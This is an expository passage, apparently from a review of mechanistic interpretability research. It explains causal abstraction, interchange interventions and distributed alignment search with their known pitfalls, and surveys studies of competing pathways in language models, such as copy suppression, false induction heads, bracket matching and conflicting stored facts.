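Causal abstraction needs an algorithm with named variables and a map that assigns each variable to a part of the network. For example, a network might receive three numbers, a, b and c, and output (a + b) × c. A natural algorithm first computes t = a + b and then multiplies it by c. The network has two hidden units, h₁ = t + c and h₂ = t − c, and outputs (h₁² − h₂²)/4, which equals t × c. The researcher wants to know which part of the hidden layer, if any, corresponds to t.

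An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base input but gives t the value it has on the source input. Suppose the base is a = 1, b = 2, c = 4 and the source is a = 2, b = 3, c = 1. This changes t from 3 to 5, so the algorithm's output changes from 12 to 20. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, replaces part of the hidden layer's values with those from the source run, and checks whether the network also outputs 20.

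| Part swapped | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | −1 | 12 |
| Unit h₁ | 6 | −1 | 8.75 |
| Unit h₂ | 7 | 4 | 8.25 |
| The direction in which both units rise together | 9 | 1 | 20 |

Swapping a single unit gives the wrong output because each unit mixes t with c. But h₁ + h₂ equals 2t, so the direction in which both units rise equally carries the total. The sum is 6 on the base and 10 on the source, so swapping along this direction raises each unit by 2.

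Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/N²) Σ_b Σ_s [network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]

The base b and the source s each range over all N inputs, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Most tasks have too many inputs to test every pair, so researchers test a sample. In the example, the direction for t has an IIA of 1.

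The test can also rule out an algorithm that gives the right outputs, such as computing a × c and b × c and then adding them. The hidden layer is in the same state for the inputs (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4), but a × c is 4 for the first and 8 for the second, so no part of the hidden layer can hold a × c.

Nobody knows the right direction in a trained network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions to swap, and starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activation space. For each pair of inputs, the procedure rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the algorithm's answer more probable. After training, the researcher measures IIA on new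 pairs.

DAS searches for a swap that produces the predicted output. A high IIA therefore shows that such a swap exists, but the network may not normally use that part of its activations in that way.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of one network can pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

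Eighty-five of the subnetworks computed XOR perfectly when run alone. For each of these circuits, the researchers looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 labellings, an average of 536 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold their variables. They found 159 maps with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

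The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so a language model's many tasks might also reduce the number somewhat. Méloux and colleagues could not list all the explanations of a large network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

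Some of these explanations are redescriptions. For one XOR network, the researchers list 56 logical formulas, of which four had maps with perfect IIA. Two of the four are:

- At least one input is 1, and it is not true that both are.
- It is not true that both inputs are 1 or that neither is.

The first formula seems to describe a network with a judge, since one neuron supports a yes when it detects a 1 and another blocks the yes when both inputs are 1. In the second formula, both neurons support a no and nothing supports a yes. But the two formulas use the same neurons. The neuron labelled "at least one" in one formula is labelled "neither" in the other, and the meanings of its high and low values are exchanged. We can't tell the formulas apart by swapping values, because they predict the same result for every swap.

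The remaining two formulas only add a repeated check for "at least one", so all four use the same two quantities. The test eliminated the other 52 formulas. The large counts make the disagreement look worse than it was in this network, but the location of "at least one" was still ambiguous because either of two neurons could hold it.

A researcher who reports a judge with perfect IIA has found one account that fits. To call this *the* judge, the researcher would have to rule out rival accounts, especially those without a judge. Méloux and colleagues point out that choosing the simplest account isn't enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also consider the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that helps people predict or control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but accounts with and without a judge can be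 equally useful for prediction.

### Maps that are too flexible

Linear maps such as the rotation in DAS are a choice, because the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that one can then align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

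- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The network for (a + b) × c violates the second condition, which is why a causal test could rule out an algorithm for it. Transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the condition, if we ignore rounding.

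Such a map exists under these conditions because every activation identifies its input. A flexible enough map can therefore work out the input and compute any variable that the algorithm names. After the swap, it can select an activation that leads to the required output. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, while the network only supplies a distinct activation for each input and a way to produce each output. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

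Their experiments show that training can find such maps, even for networks that cannot do the task. They used the "Mary and John" task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. When the map was a neural network of up to eight layers, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained Pythia models of every size tested. These models had random weights, so a trained judge of word order cannot explain the result.

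The 410M model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training. Linear maps approached perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. In a much smaller network that compared pairs of vectors, flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% before the network was trained. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables were harder to find in that network's later layers, but this pattern disappeared with flexible maps.

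Some alignments failed in practice. An algorithm that copied the first vector stayed at around 50% with all the maps, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of the most flexible map. The maps for the name task also failed on test sentences with names that were absent from the training sentences. This failure had not appeared on the ordinary test sentences, which reused the training names.

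The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, and the architecture gives some reason to prefer linear ones. Attention heads and MLP blocks start by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can pick out a direction in one step. They would need much more computation to use a variable that only an eight-layer network can decode. A rotation is also much less able than such a network to compute the variable itself.

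But this does not prove that networks store variables linearly, and researchers have found some variables that seem to be stored nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps on the name task but say they cannot formally justify this. Their linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task. They recommend using only linear maps if there is independent reason to expect a linear code, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

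### A patch that opens an unused path

A linear map can mislead even in a network with three hidden units. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed one that copies its input x to its output:

- Hidden units: h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
- Output: 2h₂ + h₃

The input reaches the output through h₃. Unit h₁ is called disconnected because the output ignores it. Unit h₂ is called dormant because it could change the output but is always 0.

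With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. The other swap replaces the component along the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise together. Their sum is 1 on the base and 5 on the source, so this swap adds 2 to each unit. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

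Both swaps have perfect IIA, but the second works only because it transfers the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, into h₂, which the network doesn't otherwise use. The patch activates a path from the variable to the output that is inactive in every ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that records which name comes first in the "Mary and John" task. One search covered the hidden units of the MLP block in layer 8, which earlier researchers had not found to contribute significantly to the task. The block has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on its output, which leaves many disconnected directions for DAS to use.

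The researchers measured how much a swap reduced the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name, where a 100% reduction closes the gap on average. Swapping the learned direction reduced the gap by 46.7%, whereas swapping the entire hidden activation widened it by 8%. They then removed the disconnected part of the direction. If the network used this direction, the effect should have persisted, but the reduction fell to 13.5%. In the same kind of test on a direction learned in the residual stream, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

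In the three-unit network, the choice of coordinates determines which direction is the real one. Makelov and colleagues show that after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the illusory direction takes the role of h₃, and of the other two directions, one is disconnected and the other dormant. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP block's hidden units with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Makelov and colleagues therefore regard the GPT-2 result as a real illusion.

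Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute this interpretation in a published reply. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, is that a direction found by DAS is still useful for predicting and manipulating the model's behaviour. This is a good defence of DAS as a tool for control, but it does little to show that the model contains a judge. If a patch makes a model output "invalid" through a normally dormant path, the researcher has learned how to add a veto but hasn't shown that the model already used one.

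### When a part has more effect than the whole

A control that requires no training is to swap the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, applied this control to many learned directions. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completed movie reviews, and they swapped the last state before the output between a positive and a negative review. Swapping the whole state had exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, while swapping one direction learned by DAS had three times that effect.

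This happens because the effects of perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of about −2. The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so DAS selects a direction whose effect the rest of the state would normally counteract. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

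The same thing happens inside the network, where it can lead researchers to locate a variable in the wrong place. In six small models, swapping the whole state had no detectable effect in the expected direction at 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region. DAS produced a significant effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input, but a researcher who checked only whether DAS had an effect would still conclude that the variable was almost everywhere.

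Comparison with the whole state cannot settle every case. In the three-unit network, the illusory direction would pass because it has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole hidden layer. In GPT-2 small, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%).

Genuine components can also cancel each other. In network B, the score pairs (0.6, −0.4) and (0.2, 0.4) give the same output score, so swapping the whole state between these two inputs leaves the output score unchanged. Swapping only s₂ into the first input raises the output score, because s₂ is a real judge that the network uses on every input. A whole-state swap can hide the effect of a judge that opposes the answer, so a component whose swap has a larger effect than the whole-state swap needs further investigation but is not thereby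 refuted. The researcher can then check whether the direction varies in ordinary runs and whether its effect remains after removing any disconnected part.

### Three hypotheses about a pronoun

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used DAS to compare three mechanisms in the same models. In their task, a text introduces a technician with the pronoun "they", then mentions a customer with the pronoun "she", and finally leaves a blank for a pronoun that refers to the technician. A model could fill it in three ways:

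- *Group binding* retrieves the pronoun that the text attached to the technician ("they").
- *Recency* repeats the latest pronoun ("she").
- *Stereotype* uses the pronoun that the model associates with the occupation ("he").

Trinley and colleagues applied a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap to six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 13 billion weights. They first used mixed data to search for the best layer for each mechanism. Every mechanism scored an IIA of at least 0.60 in every model, and in Gemma-2-9B both group binding and recency scored 1.00. They acknowledge that these scores are hard to interpret, because two mechanisms can both score well just by predicting the same pronoun.

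They therefore built three datasets of 14,400 examples. In each, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun from the source text and the third predicts a different one. Group binding in Gemma-2-9B scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on these datasets. If group binding and recency both predict "she", a high score may support either, and only the stereotype hypothesis can be told apart. The researchers explain that three pronouns are too few to separate all the mechanisms in one dataset.

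Next they froze the subspace learned for each mechanism and tested it on all three datasets, much as the transfer tests for phantom specialization ran each circuit on every kind of input. In the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which are typical, recency differs from the other mechanisms. Guessing among three pronouns would score about 0.33.

| Subspace learned for | Binding and stereotype agree | Recency and stereotype agree | Binding and recency agree |
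|---|---|---|---|
| Group binding | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Stereotype | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Recency | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The subspaces for group binding and stereotype succeed and fail on the same datasets. Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two overlap and that recency is distinct, although their summary still describes three separable subspaces. The transfer test supports two mechanisms better than three. A researcher who relied only on separate IIA scores would have counted three.

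Another problem is that Qwen2.5-7B's stereotype scores of 0.95 to 1.00 do not distinguish an association with occupations from a general preference for "he". The researchers determined each model's stereotypes by prompting it for a pronoun without context, and Qwen2.5-7B produced "he" for every occupation except nurse. A subspace that only pushed this model towards "he" would therefore score almost perfectly as a stereotype mechanism. Separating the two explanations would require many occupations for which the model produces "she" or "they" without context.

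Trinley and colleagues also combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the probabilities of the pronouns. The similarity between its predictions and the models' actual probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. Simpler formulas often did nearly as well, so a high score alone is not strong support for all three mechanisms. In OLMo-2-13B, group binding alone reached 0.959, slightly more than the 0.953 for all three together. In Qwen2.5-7B, group binding alone reached only 0.700, against 0.915 for the full formula, so at least one of the other mechanisms improves the prediction there.

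Ablating attention heads gave evidence that doesn't depend on a learned map. The researchers looked for heads that carry the technician's own pronoun when the customer's pronoun is more recent. Removing 11 such heads from OLMo-2-1B lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, whereas removing 11 random heads lowered it by 7 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, each kind of ablation lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the finding doesn't extend to all the models.

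### Choosing inputs on which the hypotheses disagree

Suppose a researcher thinks that a subspace holds a verdict on whether a sum is right, while a colleague thinks it records how familiar the written answer looks. Right answers are often familiar, so the two hypotheses might predict the same output on 90% of swaps. If p is the share of swaps on which they agree, then

IIA = p × (score where they agree) + (1 − p) × (score where they disagree)

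A network that only records familiarity would match the correctness hypothesis on all the swaps where the two hypotheses agree and on none where they disagree. The correctness hypothesis would then have an IIA of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 even though it is wrong. Only the score on the remaining 10% of swaps can distinguish the hypotheses. The researcher should therefore report that score separately and collect more of those cases, such as right sums with unusual numbers and wrong sums with familiar answers.

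These cases must also be ones that the search did not use. In the experiment on names, flexible maps passed on new sentences with names they had been fitted on, but failed on new names. For sums, a proper held-out test would use numbers and wordings that the researcher did not use to fit the subspace. Trinley and colleagues set aside a fifth of their examples, but their texts come from templates, so a held-out example may closely resemble one used in training.

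Another control is to run the same search, with the same kind of map and amount of training data, on a copy of the network with random weights. An IIA of 0.95 in the trained network means little if the untrained copy reaches 0.90, because the search can then produce most of the score without anything the network learned. Trinley and colleagues report no such control for their subspaces. A low score in the untrained copy would not rule out a dormant path in the trained network. Ruling that out requires the checks that Makelov and colleagues used.

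The most important alternative to a judging subnetwork is a single score with two cutoffs, as in network A. The two hypotheses predict different results when a researcher swaps part of the network's state between inputs that have the same output score but opposite verdicts. If the network has only one score, swapping any part of the state should leave the output score unchanged. If it has a separate verdict, swapping only the verdict should change the output score, as it does in network B. In a language model, the researcher could look for prompts that have nearly the same difference between the "valid" and "invalid" logits but get opposite verdicts from a probe. The researcher could then fit the subspace on other prompts and make the swap.

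## Do pathways inside one model favour different answers?

Suppose a language model completes the sentence "The capital of France is". One pathway through the network adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", another adds 2 to the logit of "Rome", and "Paris" wins by 1. Removing the second pathway raises the margin to 3. The second pathway may have computed its support for "Rome" from separate evidence, in which case part of the model favours a different answer. Or it may only respond to the first pathway, for example by raising the runner-up's logit whenever one answer gets too far ahead.

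### Adding up the contributions

The last vector in the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. After rescaling it, the network computes a token's logit as its dot product with a vector that stands for the token. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each component has its own share of every logit:

contribution of component c to token t = (δ_c · u_t) / r

Here δ_c is the vector that the component adds at the last position, u_t is the token's vector, and r is the number the network divides by when rescaling, taken from the intact run. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026, *Where Knowledge Collides*) found that the contributions added up to the actual logits to within 0.0001 in the models they examined. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the whole residual stream after an intermediate layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining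 layers added nothing.

Only differences between logits affect the answer. Adding 2 to the logit for "Rome" changes its margin over "Paris" by the same amount as subtracting 2 from the logit for "Paris". A head that adds 1 to "Paris", 1.5 to "Rome" and nothing to "Madrid" favours "Rome" over "Paris", but it also raises both relative to "Madrid".

Components of a model routinely make its predictions worse. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that most attention heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small did this for more than a quarter of the words in a sample of web text. A component that pushes towards a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of a separate judgement, and researchers have to find out what the component responds to.

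Path patching, which ACDC uses, replaces one component's output only along a chosen connection, and can reveal whether the second pathway reacts to the first. Suppose that when it does react, it adds two thirds as much to "Rome" as the first adds to "Paris". The table gives the margin in favour of "Paris".

| Intervention | Second pathway reacts to the first | Second pathway is independent |
|---|---|---|
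| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the second pathway | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the first pathway | 0 | −2 |
| Remove only what the second receives from the first | 3 | 1 |

The most obvious experiment, removing the second pathway, gives the same result under both hypotheses. Removing the first pathway can distinguish between them, but backup components may hide the difference. Cutting only the connection between the pathways avoids most of this problem.

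A pathway that reacts to another pathway's answer could still be judging it, because any judge has to receive the answer it judges. A judging pathway would oppose wrong answers more than right ones, while a fixed reaction would oppose both equally. An independent pathway may not evaluate the first pathway's answer. It supports a different answer, and the two conflict only when the network adds their outputs.

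### Heads that lower a predicted name

The best-known opposing heads belong to the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names. In the intact model, the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average. Replacing the contribution of any of the three name mover heads cut this margin sharply, while replacing that of head 7 in layer 10 or head 10 in layer 11 increased it.

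Wang and colleagues called these two heads negative name movers. Like the name movers, they attend to the correct name, but they lower its logit. They would do the same to almost any name. When the researchers computed the heads' output if they attended to a single name, that name was among the five tokens lowered most 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model "hedge". In training, a model's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising one name's probability from 98% to 99% lowers the penalty by only 0.01 if that name is right, but raises it by 0.69 if the other name is right, because the other name's probability has fallen from 2% to 1%.

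McDougall and colleagues then studied head 7 in layer 10 on ordinary web text and described its main role as copy suppression. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights fit this description. For 96% of the vocabulary, when the head's input predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. When it attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most for 85% of the vocabulary. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except suppress tokens the model already predicts, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained, measured by KL divergence.

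That percentage depends on the measure, and it fell to 45% when the researchers counted the absolute change in the training penalty for each word. Keeping only the attention half or only the output half of the mechanism also preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other heads, so a high score is not unique to copy suppression.

A path-specific intervention gives better evidence that the head reacts to an earlier prediction. In the "Mary and John" task, McDougall and colleagues replaced only what the two negative heads receive from the name movers. The heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a difference in attention (which can range from −1 to 1) of 0.08 for the head in layer 10 and 0.0006 for the head in layer 11. This means the negative name movers react to the name movers' output, at least on this task, but it is less clear which part of that output they react to.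 The part that raises the right name's logit mattered slightly less to the layer-10 head's attention than the rest of the output.

Copy suppression is a poor candidate for a check on whether an answer is right. It reduces support for a predicted token that has already appeared, which works against the right answer in the "Mary and John" task. On web text, the head in layer 10 improved predictions on average, but it made them worse almost as often as it made them better. Removing its direct contribution changed the model from overconfident overall to underconfident. The head is more like a general brake on copying, as it also opposes the continuation of repeated random sequences, where there is no question about names to answer.

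The negative heads also contribute to self-repair, because they have less to suppress once a researcher removes the name movers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to these two heads. They also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there.

### Later layers that follow wrong examples

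In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied a conflict between the middle and the end of a model. They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new case. The examples had correct labels in one condition and systematically swapped labels in another, so that every vegetable might be labelled "sport". They tested 11 models, with 410 million to 20 billion weights, on 14 text datasets.

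Using the logit lens, the researchers found similar accuracy with right and wrong examples in the early layers. The accuracies then diverged within a few layers, usually between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. After that point, accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. The researchers then switched off the attention heads or the MLP blocks in the late layers. The table shows average accuracy in percent with swapped labels, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

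| Model | Intact | Late attention heads off | Late MLP blocks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

In GPT-J, the late heads account for most of the harm. With right labels, switching them off lowered accuracy by only about one point. The late heads have no such effect in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models. Even in GPT-J, accuracy without the late heads was 47.6%, far below the 65.5% that the intact model reached with right examples, so it would overstate the result to say that the middle layers computed the right answer and the later ones discarded it.

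Halawi and colleagues traced the effect to what they call false induction heads. For a new case such as "beet", these heads attend to the labels of similar earlier cases and raise the logits of those labels, such as "sport". Removing five of these heads, about 1% of a model's total, reduced the gap between right and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% and had almost no effect when the examples were right.

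A model that follows swapped labels may not be making a mistake. The swap is consistent within each prompt, so "sport" is the right answer if the task is to continue the pattern. The middle layers could be identifying what a beet is, while the late heads identify which label this prompt gives to things like beets. This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when the labels were random and there was no pattern to learn. In GPT-J, random labels lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points and swapped labels lowered it by 28.

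The late heads may not be an independent source of evidence, even though they use the labels in the prompt while the earlier answer comes largely from what the model learned in training. A head has to classify a beet as a vegetable before it can find the label that the prompt gives to vegetables. It may get that classification from the middle layers, in which case the late heads' wrong answer depends on the earlier, correct one.

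*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) supports this possibility with a different task, addition in which every example answer is one too high. Models divide the task into two steps and infer the second from the result of the first. The paper draws a parallel with false induction heads. It also identifies two other groups of heads that help process such examples, so copying the wrong label may be only part of the mechanism.

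It is still undecided whether false induction heads depend on the middle layers' classification. Changing what the heads receive from those layers could settle this. Suppose a prompt labels vegetables "sport" and sports "animal", and the new case is "beet". A researcher would replace the middle layers' classification of the beet with their classification of a sport, but only in the input to the false induction heads. If the heads then promote "animal", they depend on that classification. If they still promote "sport", they must match the beet to similar cases in some other way.

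### A stored fact against a statement in the prompt

A prompt can also contradict a fact the model has learned. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Francesco Ortu and colleagues traced how language models handle facts and counterfactual statements. A prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then ask where it is. The model can recall "Paris" from its weights or copy "Rome" from the prompt.

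The two answers come from different evidence, so this is where we would most expect rival estimates. In Trinley and colleagues' similar pronoun task, one mechanism retrieves the right person's pronoun and another repeats the latest one. But the pathways may still interact. A copying head might lower the prediction of "Paris" when that prediction is strong, as copy suppression does when the word has appeared before. To test this, a researcher could replace the recalled fact in the copying heads' input with a fact about another landmark. If the pathways were purely rivals, the heads would still add the same amount to "Rome" and would have no effect on "Paris".

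### Sound and faulty components in bracket matching

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicting components in a task with no misleading examples. A model reads a line of code such as "print(str(691" and must close the two open brackets. The seven models they studied have 124 million to 7 billion weights. In all of them, each run of one to four closing brackets is a single token, so the model chooses among four tokens.

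All seven models were almost perfect with one or two brackets. With four brackets, all four GPT-2 models scored 0%, Llama2-7B scored 1%, and CodeLlama-7B, which has additional training on code, scored 87%. With three brackets, GPT-2 medium scored 93% and the larger GPT-2 XL scored 0%, so larger models were not always more accurate.

The researchers scored each head separately by checking which of the four tokens its output raised most. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were at least 70% accurate for only one of the four bracket counts, six for two, and one for all four. That last head, in layer 30, was almost always right, while the complete model averaged 96%. GPT-2 XL always failed with three brackets, even though one of its heads was accurate for one, two and three, so that head could favour the right answer when the model's output was wrong.

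Rai and colleagues conclude that the models have "sound mechanisms" but that "faulty mechanisms" overshadow them. To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four brackets. Amplifying up to 60 heads had a similar effect in every model except GPT-2 small, which still failed with four brackets.

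The test was easy. Within each sub-task, the prompts came from one template and differed only in a three-digit number, so the researchers selected the heads on examples nearly identical to those in the test. They concede that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit. On arithmetic, where the prompts vary more, the largest gain was about 20 percentage points, for multiplication in Pythia-6.9B, and several other gains were below 3 points.

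Also, many of the faulty components probably don't estimate anything. A head that raises the token for two brackets on every prompt would be 100% accurate when two are needed and 0% accurate otherwise. It would count as a specialist without using any information about the code. Such a fixed preference is neither a rival estimate nor a reaction to another pathway. Rai and colleagues found no components that reliably promoted a token only when it was right, which suggests that fixed preferences are common.

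Some components vary with the prompt but cannot express the answer exactly. An MLP neuron writes along one fixed direction, and only the strength and sign of its output change. One neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama promotes the tokens for three and four brackets when its value is positive, and the token for one bracket when it is negative. Its value averaged 1.29 when the code needed four brackets and −1.04 when it needed one, so it carries information about the number of brackets. But whenever it promotes the token for four, it also promotes the token for three, even when the code needs four.

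Rai and colleagues describe the components as making their predictions independently, but they did not test whether one component's output depends on another's. They acknowledge that their additive picture could miss components that suppress noise. In CodeLlama, the most accurate head is in the second-to-last layer, so heads in earlier layers cannot depend on its output, and neither can the other heads in its layer, which operate in parallel. But the accurate head could still depend on earlier components, and those could depend on each other. Settling the question would require cutting the connections between individual components and measuring whether the later ones still promote the same tokens.

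### Two stored facts about one person

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou created conflicts within models' own memory. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. They then continued training GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B on these texts. For comparison, they trained a clean copy of each model on only one biography per person.

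When GPT-2 XL had to name a person's university, the logit lens showed the conflicted and clean versions becoming more certain at the same pace up to layer 40 of 48. The clean version then became almost certain, while the conflicted one became less certain again. The other three models followed a similar pattern. These results show the layers where the conflict affects the prediction, but both facts could be present in earlier layers in a form the logit lens doesn't detect.

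For each person, the researchers listed the 30 heads that added most to the first fact and the 30 that added most to the second, then discarded the heads on both lists. The remaining heads specialised in one fact, at least for that person. More than half of the listed heads supported both facts, perhaps because they favour universities in general.

Pham and colleagues repeated the procedure with DynamicQA, a collection of real facts, some of which change over time or are disputed. These conflicts are only partly natural. The researchers again trained the models on contradictory texts, but the models had already learned about many of the subjects in their original training. The table shows the average number of specialised heads, and how often the answer switched to the other fact when the researchers set the output of the winning fact's specialised heads to zero.

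| Model | Specialised heads, invented people | Specialised heads, real facts | Answers switched, invented people | Answers switched, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 13.4 | 10.6 | 67% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 | 5.0 | 84% | 41% |
| OPT-2.7B | 13.9 | 7.1 | 99% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.3 | 5.3 | 82% | 20% |

Synthetic conflicts had 1.3 to 2 times as many specialised heads as conflicts about real facts, a moderate difference, although the paper's abstract calls these heads "far more common" in synthetic conflicts. The difference in effect was larger. In Qwen3-4B, removing the specialised heads switched 82% of the answers about invented people but only 20% of the answers about real facts. Pham and colleagues suggest that a real fact appears many times in the original training text, in ways the experiment doesn't control, and that this leaves fewer heads that determine which alternative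 the model gives.

For invented people, the specialised heads seem specific to one fact. In every model except GPT-2 XL, removing all 30 of the winning fact's top heads switched fewer than half of the answers, while removing only the specialised ones switched more than 80%. This is probably because the full list includes heads also needed for the other fact. Separate pathways for the two facts would explain this result. Pham and colleagues favour that account, in which the more strongly activated pathway determines the answer.

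But the same result could occur if the heads that support the losing fact depend on the winning fact's signal, for example by becoming active only when that signal disappears. Pham and colleagues leave such interactions to future work, so this case is also undecided. An experiment could decide it by removing the winning fact's contribution only from the input to later heads that support the losing fact. If those heads still add the same amount to their own answer, the model contains two rival estimates. If the amount changes, at least part of the conflict comes from their response to the winning fact.

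A third possibility is an arbiter, a set of heads that selects between stored facts whatever the facts are about. This would be closer to a judging subnetwork than either pathway. Pham and colleagues took the heads that were among the top contributors for at least half of the people and replaced their outputs with those from the clean model. This switched 5% of answers about invented people in GPT-2 XL and 52% in Qwen3-4B, but at most 29% of answers about real facts in any model. They consider a universal circuit for conflicts unlikely but do not rule it out.

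Their search could have missed an arbiter, because it considered only heads that directly raise the logit of one of the two facts. An arbiter could work indirectly, like the heads in the "Mary and John" circuit that suppress attention to the wrong name. To find one, a researcher would patch each earlier head's contribution to the inputs of the specialised heads and look for heads that shift the balance between the two facts across many people.

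## Do language models check an answer with different machinery from that which produces it?

The pathways in the previous section support different answers, but none clearly evaluates an answer. Checking a worked solution is a more direct case of evaluation, because the model has to produce a verdict. Language models are often better at solving problems than at finding errors in solutions, as one would expect if solving and checking used different parts of the network.

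### A check that compares two numbers

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for those parts in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-Mini, and the general and mathematical versions of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Each prompt contains a word problem and a worked solution that gives the total twice, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The model has to label the solution as valid or invalid. In a faulty solution, only one of the two totals is wrong, either the result of the sum or the final answer. The researchers wrote eight templates with different wording and, for each type of error, generated 6,000 pairs of faulty and correct solutions from each template.

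They searched for circuits with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect, and used only pairs that the model had labelled correctly. For each template, they added the highest-ranked edges until the circuit reproduced 99 to 101% of the model's logit difference between "valid" and "invalid". This took about 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total.

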